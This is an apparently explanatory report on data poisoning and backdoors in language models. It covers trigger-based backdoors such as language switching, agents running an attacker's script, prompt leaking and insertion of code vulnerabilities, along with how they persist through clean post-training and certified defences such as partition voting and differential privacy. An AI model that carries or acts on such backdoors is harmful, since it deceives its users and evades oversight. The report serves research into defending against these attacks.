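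| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | German answers to Michael |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 4% at most |
| 400 | 100,000 | 0% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 18% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 72% |

With 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples, the model never answered in German when the prompt had another name or none. Longer training doesn't explain the result, because 5,000 poisoned examples alone still gave 0% when the model trained on them for as many steps as on the largest mixture.

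When the researchers fixed the total at 30,000 examples and varied the poisoned share, the backdoor was absent at both extremes and strongest in between. Its average rate peaked at 58.7% with 30% poison. In a separate set of runs, the rate was 36.7% with 30% poison and peaked with 35% poison, so the rise and fall is more reliable than the exact peak.

On their own, the poisoned examples are ambiguous. Each contains both the name Michael and a request for numbers, so either could be the cue for German. The model tends to associate German with the number task, which is more prominent than the name but absent from ordinary questions. The clean examples contain the number task without German, which leaves the name as the only explanation.

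To describe this, Clarke and colleagues use ridge regression, which is the one-weight model's squared error and penalty with more weights, here one for the task and one for the trigger. Let m be the number of poisoned examples and j the number of clean ones. The share of the trait that the model attributes to the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/m + c/(a + qj))

Here c measures how strongly the penalty resists changes to the trigger weight, and a does the same for the task weight. Because the task is the more prominent feature, a is much smaller than c. The constant q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned task, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task.

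For illustration, the researchers set a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean data, L is then 0.03. It rises to 0.76 if 100,000 matching clean examples are added, but stays at 0.03 if the clean examples are unrelated. With unlimited matching data, the formula becomes m/(m + c), the one-weight result for a penalty on the total loss. This upper limit is 0.77 for 5,000 poisoned examples and 0.25 for 500, and only more poison can raise it.

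The formula fits the general pattern better than the details. For a fixed total and perfectly matching clean data, it puts the peak at 50% poison. A peak at 30% or 35% would require a q of about 0.2 or 0.3, even though the clean examples had the same task and format. The formula also doesn't explain why Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model, learned the backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

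Too much clean data can still weaken a backdoor, which this explanation doesn't account for. With 500 poisoned examples, the backdoor's highest success rate in each run was 10–24% when there were 25,000 clean examples and 0–2% when there were 200,000. Clarke and colleagues connect this drop with batches that contain fewer than one poisoned example on average. One per batch can't be a general minimum, because with 1,500 poisoned examples the backdoor survived 400,000 clean ones at about one poisoned example per two batches. The gibberish backdoor in pretraining also worked when poisoned examples were spread far more thinly.

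The kind of clean data made a large difference. When general instructions replaced all the clean number lists, the rate fell to 0%. When they replaced only half, the rate started at 33.6% and dropped to 28.4% with answers from one source and to 10.4% with answers from another. Data that provide no contrast can therefore weaken this backdoor, but the backdoor partly survives if the training set includes enough number lists without the trigger.

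An experiment with handwritten digits shows the effect without any hidden signal from another model. The researchers added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The training set also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. They then tested the patch on digits they had never poisoned. Without clean images of 0 to 4 in the training set, the classifier labelled 9.8% of the patched test digits as 7. With 9,000 such images, that share rose to 60.5%. Every run had the same number of training steps.

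On the digits 0 to 4, the patch almost always worked, with or without clean data. But without clean data, the classifier also labelled 83.5% of the unpatched digits as 7. The clean images limited the behaviour to patched digits, much as clean examples limited the credential-uploading backdoor that Pallakonda and colleagues tested to its trigger date. When the poisoned examples openly show the attacker's behaviour, as in most of the attacks described above, the model can learn it without clean data, and contrast with clean examples mainly limits the behaviour to the trigger.

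Clarke and colleagues demonstrated the effect in two small language models and an image classifier, using purpose-built poisoned data. They didn't test pretraining, and most of the language-model runs trained only a small set of added weights. When they trained all the weights of Gemma-3-4b-it, it learned the backdoor in all nine runs but later lost it in six. The optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights, also mattered. Gemma-3-4b-it never answered Michael in German when trained with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW, the standard optimizer, which adapts the step size for each weight.

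## Whether later clean training removes a backdoor

Clean data can weaken a backdoor much more when it comes after the poison than when it is mixed in with it. In the experiments that held the poison count fixed, the clean data was mixed in, and adding more made little difference. Every developer trains a model further after pretraining, so a backdoor planted in web text matters only if it survives that training. Training that contradicts the attacker's behaviour usually suppresses it quickly, while unrelated clean data works slowly, but some backdoors have survived every later stage of training.

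### Clean data after the poison

Souly and colleagues tested whether clean training removes a backdoor that makes Pythia switch from English to German. Once the backdoor worked on nearly every triggered prompt, they stopped adding poison and continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The attack success rate (ASR) fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had distributed the poison across batches. The relationship was not simple, since one backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

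In a second test, a nearly finished Pythia model trained on five fully poisoned batches and then on clean text for the rest of its original schedule, about 1,000 steps. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each tenfold increase in clean training lowered it by about the same amount. Pythia's learning rate is at its lowest by then, which may have slowed the forgetting. The clean text also made the backdoor more precise, and therefore harder to discover by accident. Just after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German after a phrase that only resembled the trigger, but it soon stopped.

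Fine-tuning had a stronger effect. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on all the poisoned examples first, 100,000 harmless instructions afterwards brought the ASR close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples there were. But a similar number of harmless instructions had little effect when the poisoned examples were spread among them.

The one-weight model shows how both results can be true. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that each poisoned example closes 10% of the gap between the weight and 1. Suppose also that clean examples overlap slightly with the trigger, so every 1,000 of them shrink the weight by 3%.

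- If 100 poisoned examples come first, the weight reaches almost 1, and 100,000 clean examples then reduce it to about 0.05.
- If the same 100 examples are spread evenly among the 100,000, the weight settles between 0.76 and 0.79, because each poisoned example restores what the model has forgotten since the last one.

On this account, mixing in enough clean data would also work against the backdoor. With a million clean examples and the same 100 poisoned ones, the weight would be only about 0.3 just after each poisoned example. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning datasets had at most 100,000 examples, so their experiments don't test this.

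### Data that contradicts the backdoor

A developer can remove a backdoor with far fewer examples if the examples target it directly. Souly and colleagues backdoored two GPT-3.5-turbo models, with 90 and 180 poisoned examples out of 10,000, then fine-tuned both on questions in German with answers in English. Between 50 and 100 of these examples weakened the backdoor sharply, and 100 or more brought the attack success rate below 30%, though not to zero. On Pythia, 2,000 such examples brought it almost to zero, whether or not the model had first received general instruction training.

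None of the corrective examples contained the trigger. The researchers knew what the backdoor did, so they could use these examples to train the model not to answer in German at all.

The other approach is to correct the response to the trigger itself. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models, using about 500 poisoned examples per backdoor. They then trained each model for 20 more steps on ordinary web text, inserting one backdoor's trigger into 1% of the documents and leaving the text after it unchanged. These roughly 200 corrective examples suppressed the targeted backdoor. As a control, they ran the same 20 steps without triggers, and the ASR did not change.

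Twenty steps of training on unrelated clean data is a short test, so this result doesn't conflict with the slow forgetting in Pythia and Llama. It also shows that a relevant example does much more to remove a backdoor than an unrelated one.

Correcting one backdoor sometimes suppressed others, which matters because a defender normally doesn't know the trigger. In Llama-3.1-8B, teaching the model to ignore the German trigger also disabled the French one. Two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence were much more resistant and mostly survived when the researchers targeted a different kind of backdoor. All eight triggers consisted of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore strings of that form.

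Training a model to ignore one trigger can also disable another, even when both backdoors come from pretraining. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of French and English models whose pretraining data deliberately included 25,600 poisoned samples for each of two language-switching triggers. Both triggers worked more than 98% of the time in the 8- and 24-billion-parameter models. When Bouger and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model to ignore one of them, the other stopped working too.

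### What ordinary post-training corrects

Developers don't usually have a particular backdoor in mind during post-training. They train the model on helpful answers and refusals, and whether this removes a backdoor seems to depend on what the attacker taught the model to do.

Early studies disagreed about how well later clean training removes a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to have backdoors, such as one that made them insert vulnerabilities into code. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, the backdoors persisted through standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Fine-tuning on good answers was the most effective countermeasure, especially for smaller models. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the poisoning took place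 after pretraining and used large amounts of malicious data, so it only approximated an attack through web text.

Zhang and colleagues therefore put the poison in the pretraining data, at a rate of 0.1%. They then fine-tuned their models on helpful and safe answers and trained them on preferences between answers, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). Three of their four attacks had a measurable effect afterwards:

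- The gibberish backdoor still worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts.
- A backdoor that made models repeat their private instructions persisted, and was stronger in larger models.
- A bias towards particular products or false facts, which needed no trigger, also persisted.
- A backdoor for complying with harmful requests did not make the models measurably less safe.

Post-training contradicted the last attack most directly, because the clean data included safe responses to harmful requests. That may not be the whole explanation, since the poisoned models often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may not have been capable enough to learn the full behaviour.

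More capable models gave a similar result. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor for harmful requests while fine-tuning four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, gave an ASR above 90%. Clean preference training then brought the ASR close to zero at every size, whether it used DPO or reinforcement learning with a reward model (a second model trained to score answers).

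### A backdoor that stops working may still be there

An attack success rate of zero doesn't prove that the model has forgotten the backdoor. Sanderson and colleagues describe their backdoor as deactivated rather than eliminated. Their best evidence comes from reinforcement learning on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. Poisoning 5% of the preference data had no meaningful effect on a model fine-tuned on clean data, but it restored the backdoor in a model whose fine-tuning data had also been poisoned. The earlier poison must have left something in the model that clean preference training would only have hidden.

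Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, backdoored Qwen3-8B to misuse its tools, then tested a defense that doesn't require knowing the trigger. The defender plants a second, known backdoor and trains the model to ignore it, hoping this also removes the first. Planting the second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. Training the model to ignore the second then disabled nearly all the original backdoors that remained.

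The researchers also examined which words ranked highest in the model's intermediate layers before it answered. In the one case illustrated, a model that behaved normally on the original trigger after the clean-up still had words related to that trigger among the leading candidates. This doesn't show that the harmful action would return, but it does suggest that later training can stop a model from acting on a trigger it still recognises.

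### An agent backdoor that survives three stages

The best evidence that a pretraining backdoor can survive realistic post-training comes from the main experiments of Hu and colleagues. Qwen3 models of three sizes learned to run an attacker's script from pretraining data that was 0.1% poison. The models then went through three stages of clean post-training: fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples, training on 9,369 pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

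The table gives the final ASR, averaged over three training runs. A prompt counts as a success in the "any of 32" columns if at least one of 32 attempts runs the script. The ordinary trigger is a file path containing a company's name.

| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, any of 32 | Ordinary trigger, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
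| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Models trained without poison never ran the script. Results for the same configuration varied, from 24% to 84% for the middle-sized model with the ordinary trigger, but the averages rose with model size in every column.

For the largest model and the ordinary trigger, the first stage, fine-tuning, raised the backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) from 30% to 92%. Hu and colleagues say the rate was lower after pretraining because the base model hadn't yet learned the chat format in which they tested it. The ASR was then 91% after preference training and 93% after reinforcement learning.

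The preference stage used safety data from the same collection that Sanderson and colleagues used, but training on that data removed their backdoor and not this one. This is probably because their backdoor produced harmful answers, which the data marks as the worse choice. This backdoor makes an agent run a particular command when it sees a file path, and examples of polite refusals don't train the agent to avoid that. The attacks also entered training at different stages, so the comparison isn't controlled.

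### Less poison in the same pipeline

Hu and colleagues then reduced the poison for the 4-billion-parameter model and the rare string, with one run at each level.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned documents | Final ASR, any of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |

The corpus size was fixed, so these runs can't separate the effect of the poison count from that of the poisoning rate. The decline from the first row to the others may also be smaller than it looks, because the first row shows the run with the highest ASR of three at that rate, and the three averaged 10.5%. The last two rows differ by only about 6 successful prompts out of 1,000 (14 against 8), which is too few to suggest that less poison works better.

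The runs in which each model had its own compute-optimal corpus could help show whether the rate or the count determines persistence, but their results fit neither explanation. With 50,000 documents, the smallest model should have had the highest ASR if the rate determined persistence, and all three models should have had similar ASRs if the count did. Instead, the middle model had by far the highest ASR. These were single runs, so they don't settle the question.

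Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged about 200 tokens, so the 250 that failed in this setting contained only about 50,000 tokens of poison, compared with 420,000 in the gibberish experiments. Their runs with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, are a closer match, but the attack success rate was still at most 1.4% for the rare string and 0% for the ordinary trigger in both runs that used it. Document length therefore can't explain most of the gap between the two sets of results.

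### A bias that fades more in larger models

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report nearly the opposite trend in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. The paper is mainly about how comments on public web pages reach training data, but it also covers poisoned models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The poison favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, and had no trigger. The researchers measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's chosen company than to the same statement with the names swapped.

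Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, then fine-tuned on clean chat and safety data. The next table shows how much higher the score was with 0.1% poison than for a clean model of the same size.

| Parameters | Increase after pretraining | Increase after fine-tuning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
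| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

All the models had about the same bias after pretraining, but the larger ones lost more of it in fine-tuning. Because the corpus grew with model size while the poisoning rate stayed fixed, the largest model was also trained on 20 times as much poison as the smallest.

Graf and colleagues also tested rates of 0.01% and 0.001%, so readers can compare models trained on similar amounts of poison in corpora of very different sizes.

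| Poisoned tokens | Smaller model, before and after fine-tuning | Larger model, before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 260,000–280,000 | 65 million: 9.5, then 5.5 points | 709 million: 11.1, then 1.5 points |
| 520,000–600,000 | 150 million: 16.0, then 5.3 | 1.3 billion: 11.2, then 2.3 |
| 2.6–2.8 million | 65 million: 18.6, then 7.4 | 709 million: 17.6, then 2.7 |
| 5.2–6 million | 150 million: 20.1, then 5.6 | 1.3 billion: 18.7, then 3.3 |

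In three of the four pairs, the bias after pretraining differed by less than two points, although the larger model had about ten times as much clean text. This resembles what would happen if a near-constant number of poisoned documents were enough, even for a bias without a trigger. However, the larger models also had more parameters, and the scores in the last two rows may be close to a ceiling, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clean text. After fine-tuning, the larger model had the weaker bias in every pair.

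### Why the two trends differ

Hu and colleagues found stronger backdoors in larger models after post-training, while Graf and colleagues found weaker biases. The experiments differ in corpus design, the behaviour studied and how it was measured.

The corpus design could explain part of Hu and colleagues' trend, but not Graf and colleagues', which remains when the amount of poison is about the same. Hu and colleagues gave every model 100 billion tokens, so the smallest had about 170 tokens per parameter and the largest 25. Clean text may have left less of the small model's limited capacity for the backdoor. In their runs with compute-optimal corpora, the attack success rate did not rise steadily with size, although single runs are weak evidence against a trend.

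Allowing 32 attempts at each prompt didn't create the trend. With single attempts, the ordinary trigger's ASR rises even more steeply, from 0.7% to 50.9%. More importantly, only Graf and colleagues can calculate how much of the original effect a model keeps, because Hu and colleagues' test doesn't work properly on a base model. Hu and colleagues' larger models may have learned a stronger backdoor in pretraining rather than retained more of it. For the ordinary trigger, all three sizes kept more than 90% of their ASR between the end of fine-tuning and the end of training. The final effects still move in opposite directions, so the choice to measure final strength or the share kept doesn't fully explain the conflicting results.

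The difference in behaviour is the most plausible explanation. A bias without a trigger affects ordinary answers, and fine-tuning on chat data changes those answers. If larger models learn more from each clean example, they would also lose the bias faster. A backdoor tied to a string or a kind of file path is active only on inputs that the clean data rarely or never includes, so learning more from each clean example wouldn't remove it.

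The bias in Zhang and colleagues' models persisted at sizes up to 7 billion parameters, which is partial counterevidence. But they counted any measurable effect as persistence, and Graf and colleagues' largest model also kept a small effect. Zhang and colleagues also used 100 million poisoned tokens for every model, about twice the maximum for any of Graf and colleagues' models.

No one has yet planted both a triggered action and an untriggered bias in the same models and then given those models the same post-training. The model sizes in the two studies overlap only between about 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters, so neither trend has been tested over most of the other study's range.

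## Guarantees stated as a number of poisoned examples

A developer can prove that 250 poisoned documents won't change a model's answer, but the known methods make the model much less capable. Such a proof, called a certificate, shows that a single prediction can't change if an attacker alters at most a stated number of training examples. Unlike the fraction-based guarantees from robust statistics, a certificate can also cover an input that contains a rare trigger.

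Many certificates depend on training multiple models on separate pieces of the data, so that each poisoned example affects only one or a few of them. A larger dataset allows more models, so their combined vote can tolerate more poisoned examples. With this design, adding clean data protects against backdoors even where it wouldn't protect a single model trained on all the data.

### Deep Partition Aggregation

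Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe a simple method for classifiers:

1. A hash function, which is a fixed rule for turning each training example into a number, assigns every example to one part of the dataset.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each part.
3. All the models vote on each new input, and the most popular label wins.

The hash depends only on the example itself, so inserting or deleting one example never moves the others. Each insertion therefore changes one part and one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winning label to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by two. A prediction is safe against m insertions or deletions if

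m ≤ (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

If a tie would go to the runner-up, the lead must be one vote larger. Replacing an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion. For example, if 900 of 1,200 models vote for one label and 100 vote for the runner-up, an attacker needs at least 400 insertions to change the result.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The table's last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images still have a correct, certified label.

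| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 60,000 images | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| Photographs, 50,000 images | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| Traffic signs, 39,209 images | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 36% | 56% | 4 |

A vote can never tolerate more changes than half the number of parts, so a large certificate needs many parts, which leaves less data for each model. The digits are easy enough that models trained on only 20 images each still reach 93% accuracy by voting. On the photographs, going from 50 parts to 250 weakened the certificate because the models became too inaccurate to agree.

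The certificate applies to triggered inputs even if no clean example contains the trigger. It guarantees that the answer to a triggered input is the one that models trained on clean data would have given. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, point out that this protects against a backdoor only if the trigger has no effect on a clean model. That is a reasonable assumption for a meaningless string, and it removes the need for the thousands of clean examples containing the trigger that a guarantee stated as a fraction would require.

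### Certifying a language model against 250 documents

Suppose a developer wants a certificate against 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough in the gibberish experiments. The winner must keep its majority after losing 250 votes, so even if all the models agree, the corpus must be split into at least 501 parts. With a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, each part would have about 30 billion. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is the right amount for a model with about 1.5 billion parameters.

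One compute-optimal model trained on the whole corpus would have 750 billion parameters. The 501 small models would have the same number in total, so generating text with all of them would take about as much computation as with the single model, but training them would take only 1/501 as much. The developer would lose capability, since each model would be slightly smaller than the second-smallest one in the gibberish experiments.

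Voting recovers only some of that loss, at least for images. Wang and Feizi trained a network on 1.28 million low-resolution photographs from 1,000 categories, and it labelled 52.5% of new ones correctly. They then trained 16 smaller networks, each on a sixteenth of the data. A single one of these was right 10.9% of the time, and their vote was right 18.3%. Accuracy fell much less, from 97% to 83%, when an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the top 100.

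Language models also won't always predict the same token. If 80% of them predict the winning token and 10% predict the runner-up, the developer needs 716 parts of about 21 billion tokens each.

The parts must also be independent. Levine and Feizi corrected an existing image classifier that took its normalization constants from the entire training set, because one poisoned image could have affected every model. A language model has the same problem if its developer builds the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) or a quality filter from the whole corpus. The hash would also have to assign each web page to a single part, because a page split between three parts could corrupt three votes.

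### Voting on generated text

Classifiers can vote on a label, but language models can give the same answer in different words. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰⁰ different 100-token answers, so votes on whole answers would usually be split among many of them. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) instead has the models vote on one token at a time. The winning token is added to the text, and all the models continue from there. A changed token would alter the context for every later vote, so the certificate for a passage is only as strong as the weakest certificate for any of its tokens.

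Ghitu and Wicker distinguish two guarantees. Stability means that an attacker can't change the text at all, and validity means that an attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. Suppose 500 models start an answer about cleaning a kitchen, and 245 vote for "You", 235 for "To" and the rest for other words. Five poisoned examples might be enough to change the first word to "To", which would be harmless. To make a word win that no model had chosen, the attacker would have to take over at least 160 models, drawing votes from both leading words until the new one caught up. Validity can therefore hold against far more poison than stability can.

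In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each part to choose among 150 software tools. For the median test prompt, an attacker would need to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a different tool. The models' vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor raised the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds, although a developer with enough hardware could run them in parallel.

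This is very close to the target of 250, but only for fine-tuning data. All 500 models started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor from pretraining would be in all of them and could win the vote unanimously.

The guarantees for longer text were much weaker. When Ghitu and Wicker split human preferences between answers into 20 parts, simple voting guaranteed about the first six tokens of an average answer against one altered example, and less than one token against nine. Voting did better against an actual attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data. In the case where a single model was most vulnerable, it cut the attack success rate from 49% to 6%. Some of that reduction may come from voting itself, which suppresses any word that only a minority of the models would choose.

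### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

There may be a limit to how far better algorithms could improve these certificates. Suppose that even the most data-efficient learner needs s clean examples to classify a particular input correctly. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that no defence trained on n examples can then tolerate more than a constant multiple of n/s poisoned ones.

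Intuitively, if n/s of the n examples are poisoned, a random sample of s examples contains one poisoned example on average. The learner then can't rely on getting the s clean examples it needs.

A more formal argument resembles Kearns and Li's proof. Suppose two data distributions call for different answers, and the total variation distance between them is 1%. A learner needs on the order of 100 clean examples to tell them apart. An attacker who alters about 1% of the dataset can make data from one distribution look exactly like data from the other. The closer the distributions are, the more examples the learner needs and the smaller the fraction the attacker has to alter.

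Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for three idealized classification problems, including one where each class follows a Gaussian distribution, but not in general. If the conjecture is true, partition voting is close to the best possible defence. It splits n training examples into parts of s examples and trains one model on each, giving n/s models. If those models agree well enough, their vote tolerates a number of poisoned examples equal to a fixed fraction of n/s.

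The main way to improve on this would be to find learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues used data augmentation, which trains a model on altered versions of its images. On the small photographs, models reached the same accuracy with half as much data, so the researchers could split the data into twice as many parts. This roughly doubled the number of poisoned examples the vote could tolerate. On the traffic signs, that number more than tripled.

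If the conjecture holds for language models, some abilities would be much easier to protect than others. A model may learn basic grammar from a small part of its corpus, which would make n/s large. If another ability appears only after training on all 15 trillion tokens, n/s is about 1, and no defence could guarantee protection of that ability against more than a few poisoned documents.

This describes a worst case, in which the attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can delete examples as well as insert them. The attacker can also choose different poison for each input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture therefore overestimates how well an attack works on many inputs at once, since one set of poison may not work on all of them. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*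 (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) calculates how many predictions a single poisoned dataset could change. This approach suits backdoors better, because the attacker wants the same poison to work on many triggered prompts.

### How the tolerable count grows with the data

Let s now be the number of examples in each part, and let g be the winner's lead as a share of all votes. Partition voting tolerates about

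m = gn / 2s

poisoned examples. Dividing by n gives the tolerable contamination fraction, g/2s. If the developer keeps the size of each part fixed, this fraction stays the same as the dataset grows, and the tolerable count rises in proportion to n. The guarantee then scales with γ = 1, although the experiments found γ close to zero for single models.

If the developer instead keeps the number of parts fixed as the corpus grows, the tolerable number of poisoned examples stays the same and the tolerable fraction shrinks. The table shows what happens to the 501-part example if the corpus grows a hundredfold and the models always agree.

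| How the developer uses the new data | Parts | Tokens per model | Poisoned documents tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger parts | 501 | 3 trillion | 250 |
| More parts | 50,100 | 30 billion | about 25,000 |
| Some of each | 5,010 | 300 billion | about 2,500 |

New data can thus improve the models or the guarantee, and a developer who wants both gets less of each.

Bagging follows the same rule. Each model trains on s examples drawn at random from the whole dataset, so the training sets can overlap. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, prove that a prediction survives a number of insertions just below

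n[(1 + g)^(1/s) − 1]

For large s, bagging tolerates about n · ln(1 + g)/s insertions, which is again proportional to n. If the models always agree, this is about 0.69n/s, compared with 0.5n/s for partition voting. A developer who wants to withstand 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens could therefore train each model on about 41 billion tokens instead of 30 billion. The developer has to estimate g from a limited number of models, so the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%. With 1,000 models trained on 100 digit images each, Jia and colleagues certified correct labels for 91.1% of test images against 100 poisoned examples.

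All these certificates assume that one poisoned example is enough to take over a model. The gibberish experiments suggest that an attacker needs more than 100 documents, at least for models of the size considered here. An attacker who scattered documents at random over 501 parts would need about 50,000 to put 100 in a typical part. The actual protection could therefore be about 200 times as strong as the certificate.

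Splitting the data helps in this way only because the count matters more than the fraction. Each part has about the same contamination fraction as the whole dataset, so if the fraction determined success, every model would be as vulnerable as before. Wang and Feizi make this point and demonstrate it on the low-resolution photographs. They used a single black pixel as the trigger and poisoned 1,281 images, or 0.1% of the data. The attack succeeded 67% of the time against one network and 0.35% of the time against a vote of 16 networks, each trained on about 80 of the poisoned images. When the trigger was a conspicuous black square, 80 images were enough to backdoor a network, and the vote lowered the success rate only from 99.5% to 99.0%.

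### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. Developers use it to stop models from revealing personal data, but it also limits the effect of poisoned examples. The standard method, DP-SGD, caps the effect of each example on each training step and then adds random noise. The same data can therefore produce different models, so the guarantee applies to the probability of each outcome.

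Let b be the privacy budget for one example. (The privacy literature calls it epsilon, but in this report epsilon is the contamination fraction.) In the strictest form of the guarantee, changing one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most eᵇ. Applying this m times gives a rule called group privacy:

P(outcome with m poisoned examples) ≤ e^(mb) · P(outcome without them)

The outcome could be that the finished model has a working backdoor. To keep the factor to at most 2 for 250 poisoned examples, b must be at most ln 2 / 250, or about 0.0028. That may be stricter than necessary. If clean training had a one-in-a-million chance of producing the backdoor by accident, a factor of 1,000 would keep the chance to at most one in a thousand, and b could be 0.028.

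Privately trained language models have much larger privacy budgets. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter Google model pretrained entirely with differential privacy. Its budget is at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, about 700 times too large to limit the increase in an outcome's probability to a factor of 2. If the outcome has a one-in-a-million chance without poisoning, seven poisoned sequences push the limit above 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything. The gibberish documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so a typical one would take up at least two sequences. VaultGemma's training data also repeated some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts separately.

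VaultGemma's guarantee is also slightly weaker than the strict form, because it adds a small constant δ to the limit, here about one in ten billion. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) gives the group version, in which m changes multiply δ by

(e^(mb) − 1) / (eᵇ − 1)

For seven sequences, this raises δ to only about 0.00002, so the main problem is the factor e^(mb).

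Even with this loose privacy budget, private training reduced performance considerably. VaultGemma trained on about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, yet performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. On a trivia test, it scored 11%, compared with 40% for Google's Gemma 3 model of the same size.

A limit above 100% doesn't mean that VaultGemma is easy to poison. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) describes attacks on simpler private models that did less damage than the theory allows. But voting has given stronger provable guarantees than differential privacy. On a task with 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7, Jia and colleagues used bagging to certify 97% accuracy against 50 poisoned examples. A differentially private classifier with a privacy budget of 0.3 had a certified accuracy of zero.

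For a given budget, the privacy guarantee depends only on the poison count. More data makes a small budget cheaper, however. Suppose a developer publishes the average of n numbers between 0 and 1. Changing one number moves the average by at most 1/n. If the developer adds Laplace noise (a standard kind of random noise) with scale v, the budget is b = 1/(nv), and the exponent in the group privacy rule becomes

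mb = m / (nv) = ε / v

At a fixed noise level, the guarantee depends on the contamination fraction ε, so a dataset ten times as large can contain ten times as many poisoned examples with the same guarantee.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) reports that, in its neural network experiments, DP-SGD behaved as if the noise were divided by the chance that an example enters a given batch. At a fixed batch size, that chance falls as the dataset grows, so the effective noise hiding each example increases.

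The same paper also certifies against attackers who both alter the training data and slightly change the test input. It combines either a private training method or partition voting with random noise added to the input. The experiments used the digits and small photographs, where a slight change means a small total difference in pixel values. Inserting a string into a prompt is a different kind of change, so a guarantee for a language model would need another definition of which inputs count as close.

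### Bounds on an existing training method

Partition voting, bagging and differential privacy all require developers to train models differently. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) analyses an ordinary, unmodified training algorithm. The method calculates a region that must contain the final parameters, whatever the attacker does with a limited number of examples. If every set of parameters in the region gives the same prediction, the attacker can't change that prediction. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) covers poisoning, differential privacy and unlearning, which means removing the influence of chosen examples from a model, in a single framework.

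The one-weight model shows how such a certificate works. After one pass over data with at most m poisoned documents, its weight w lies between 0 and 1 − 0.99ᵐ. If the backdoor works only when w is above one half, this bound certifies the model against up to 68 poisoned documents. In this model, adding clean data does not change that number.

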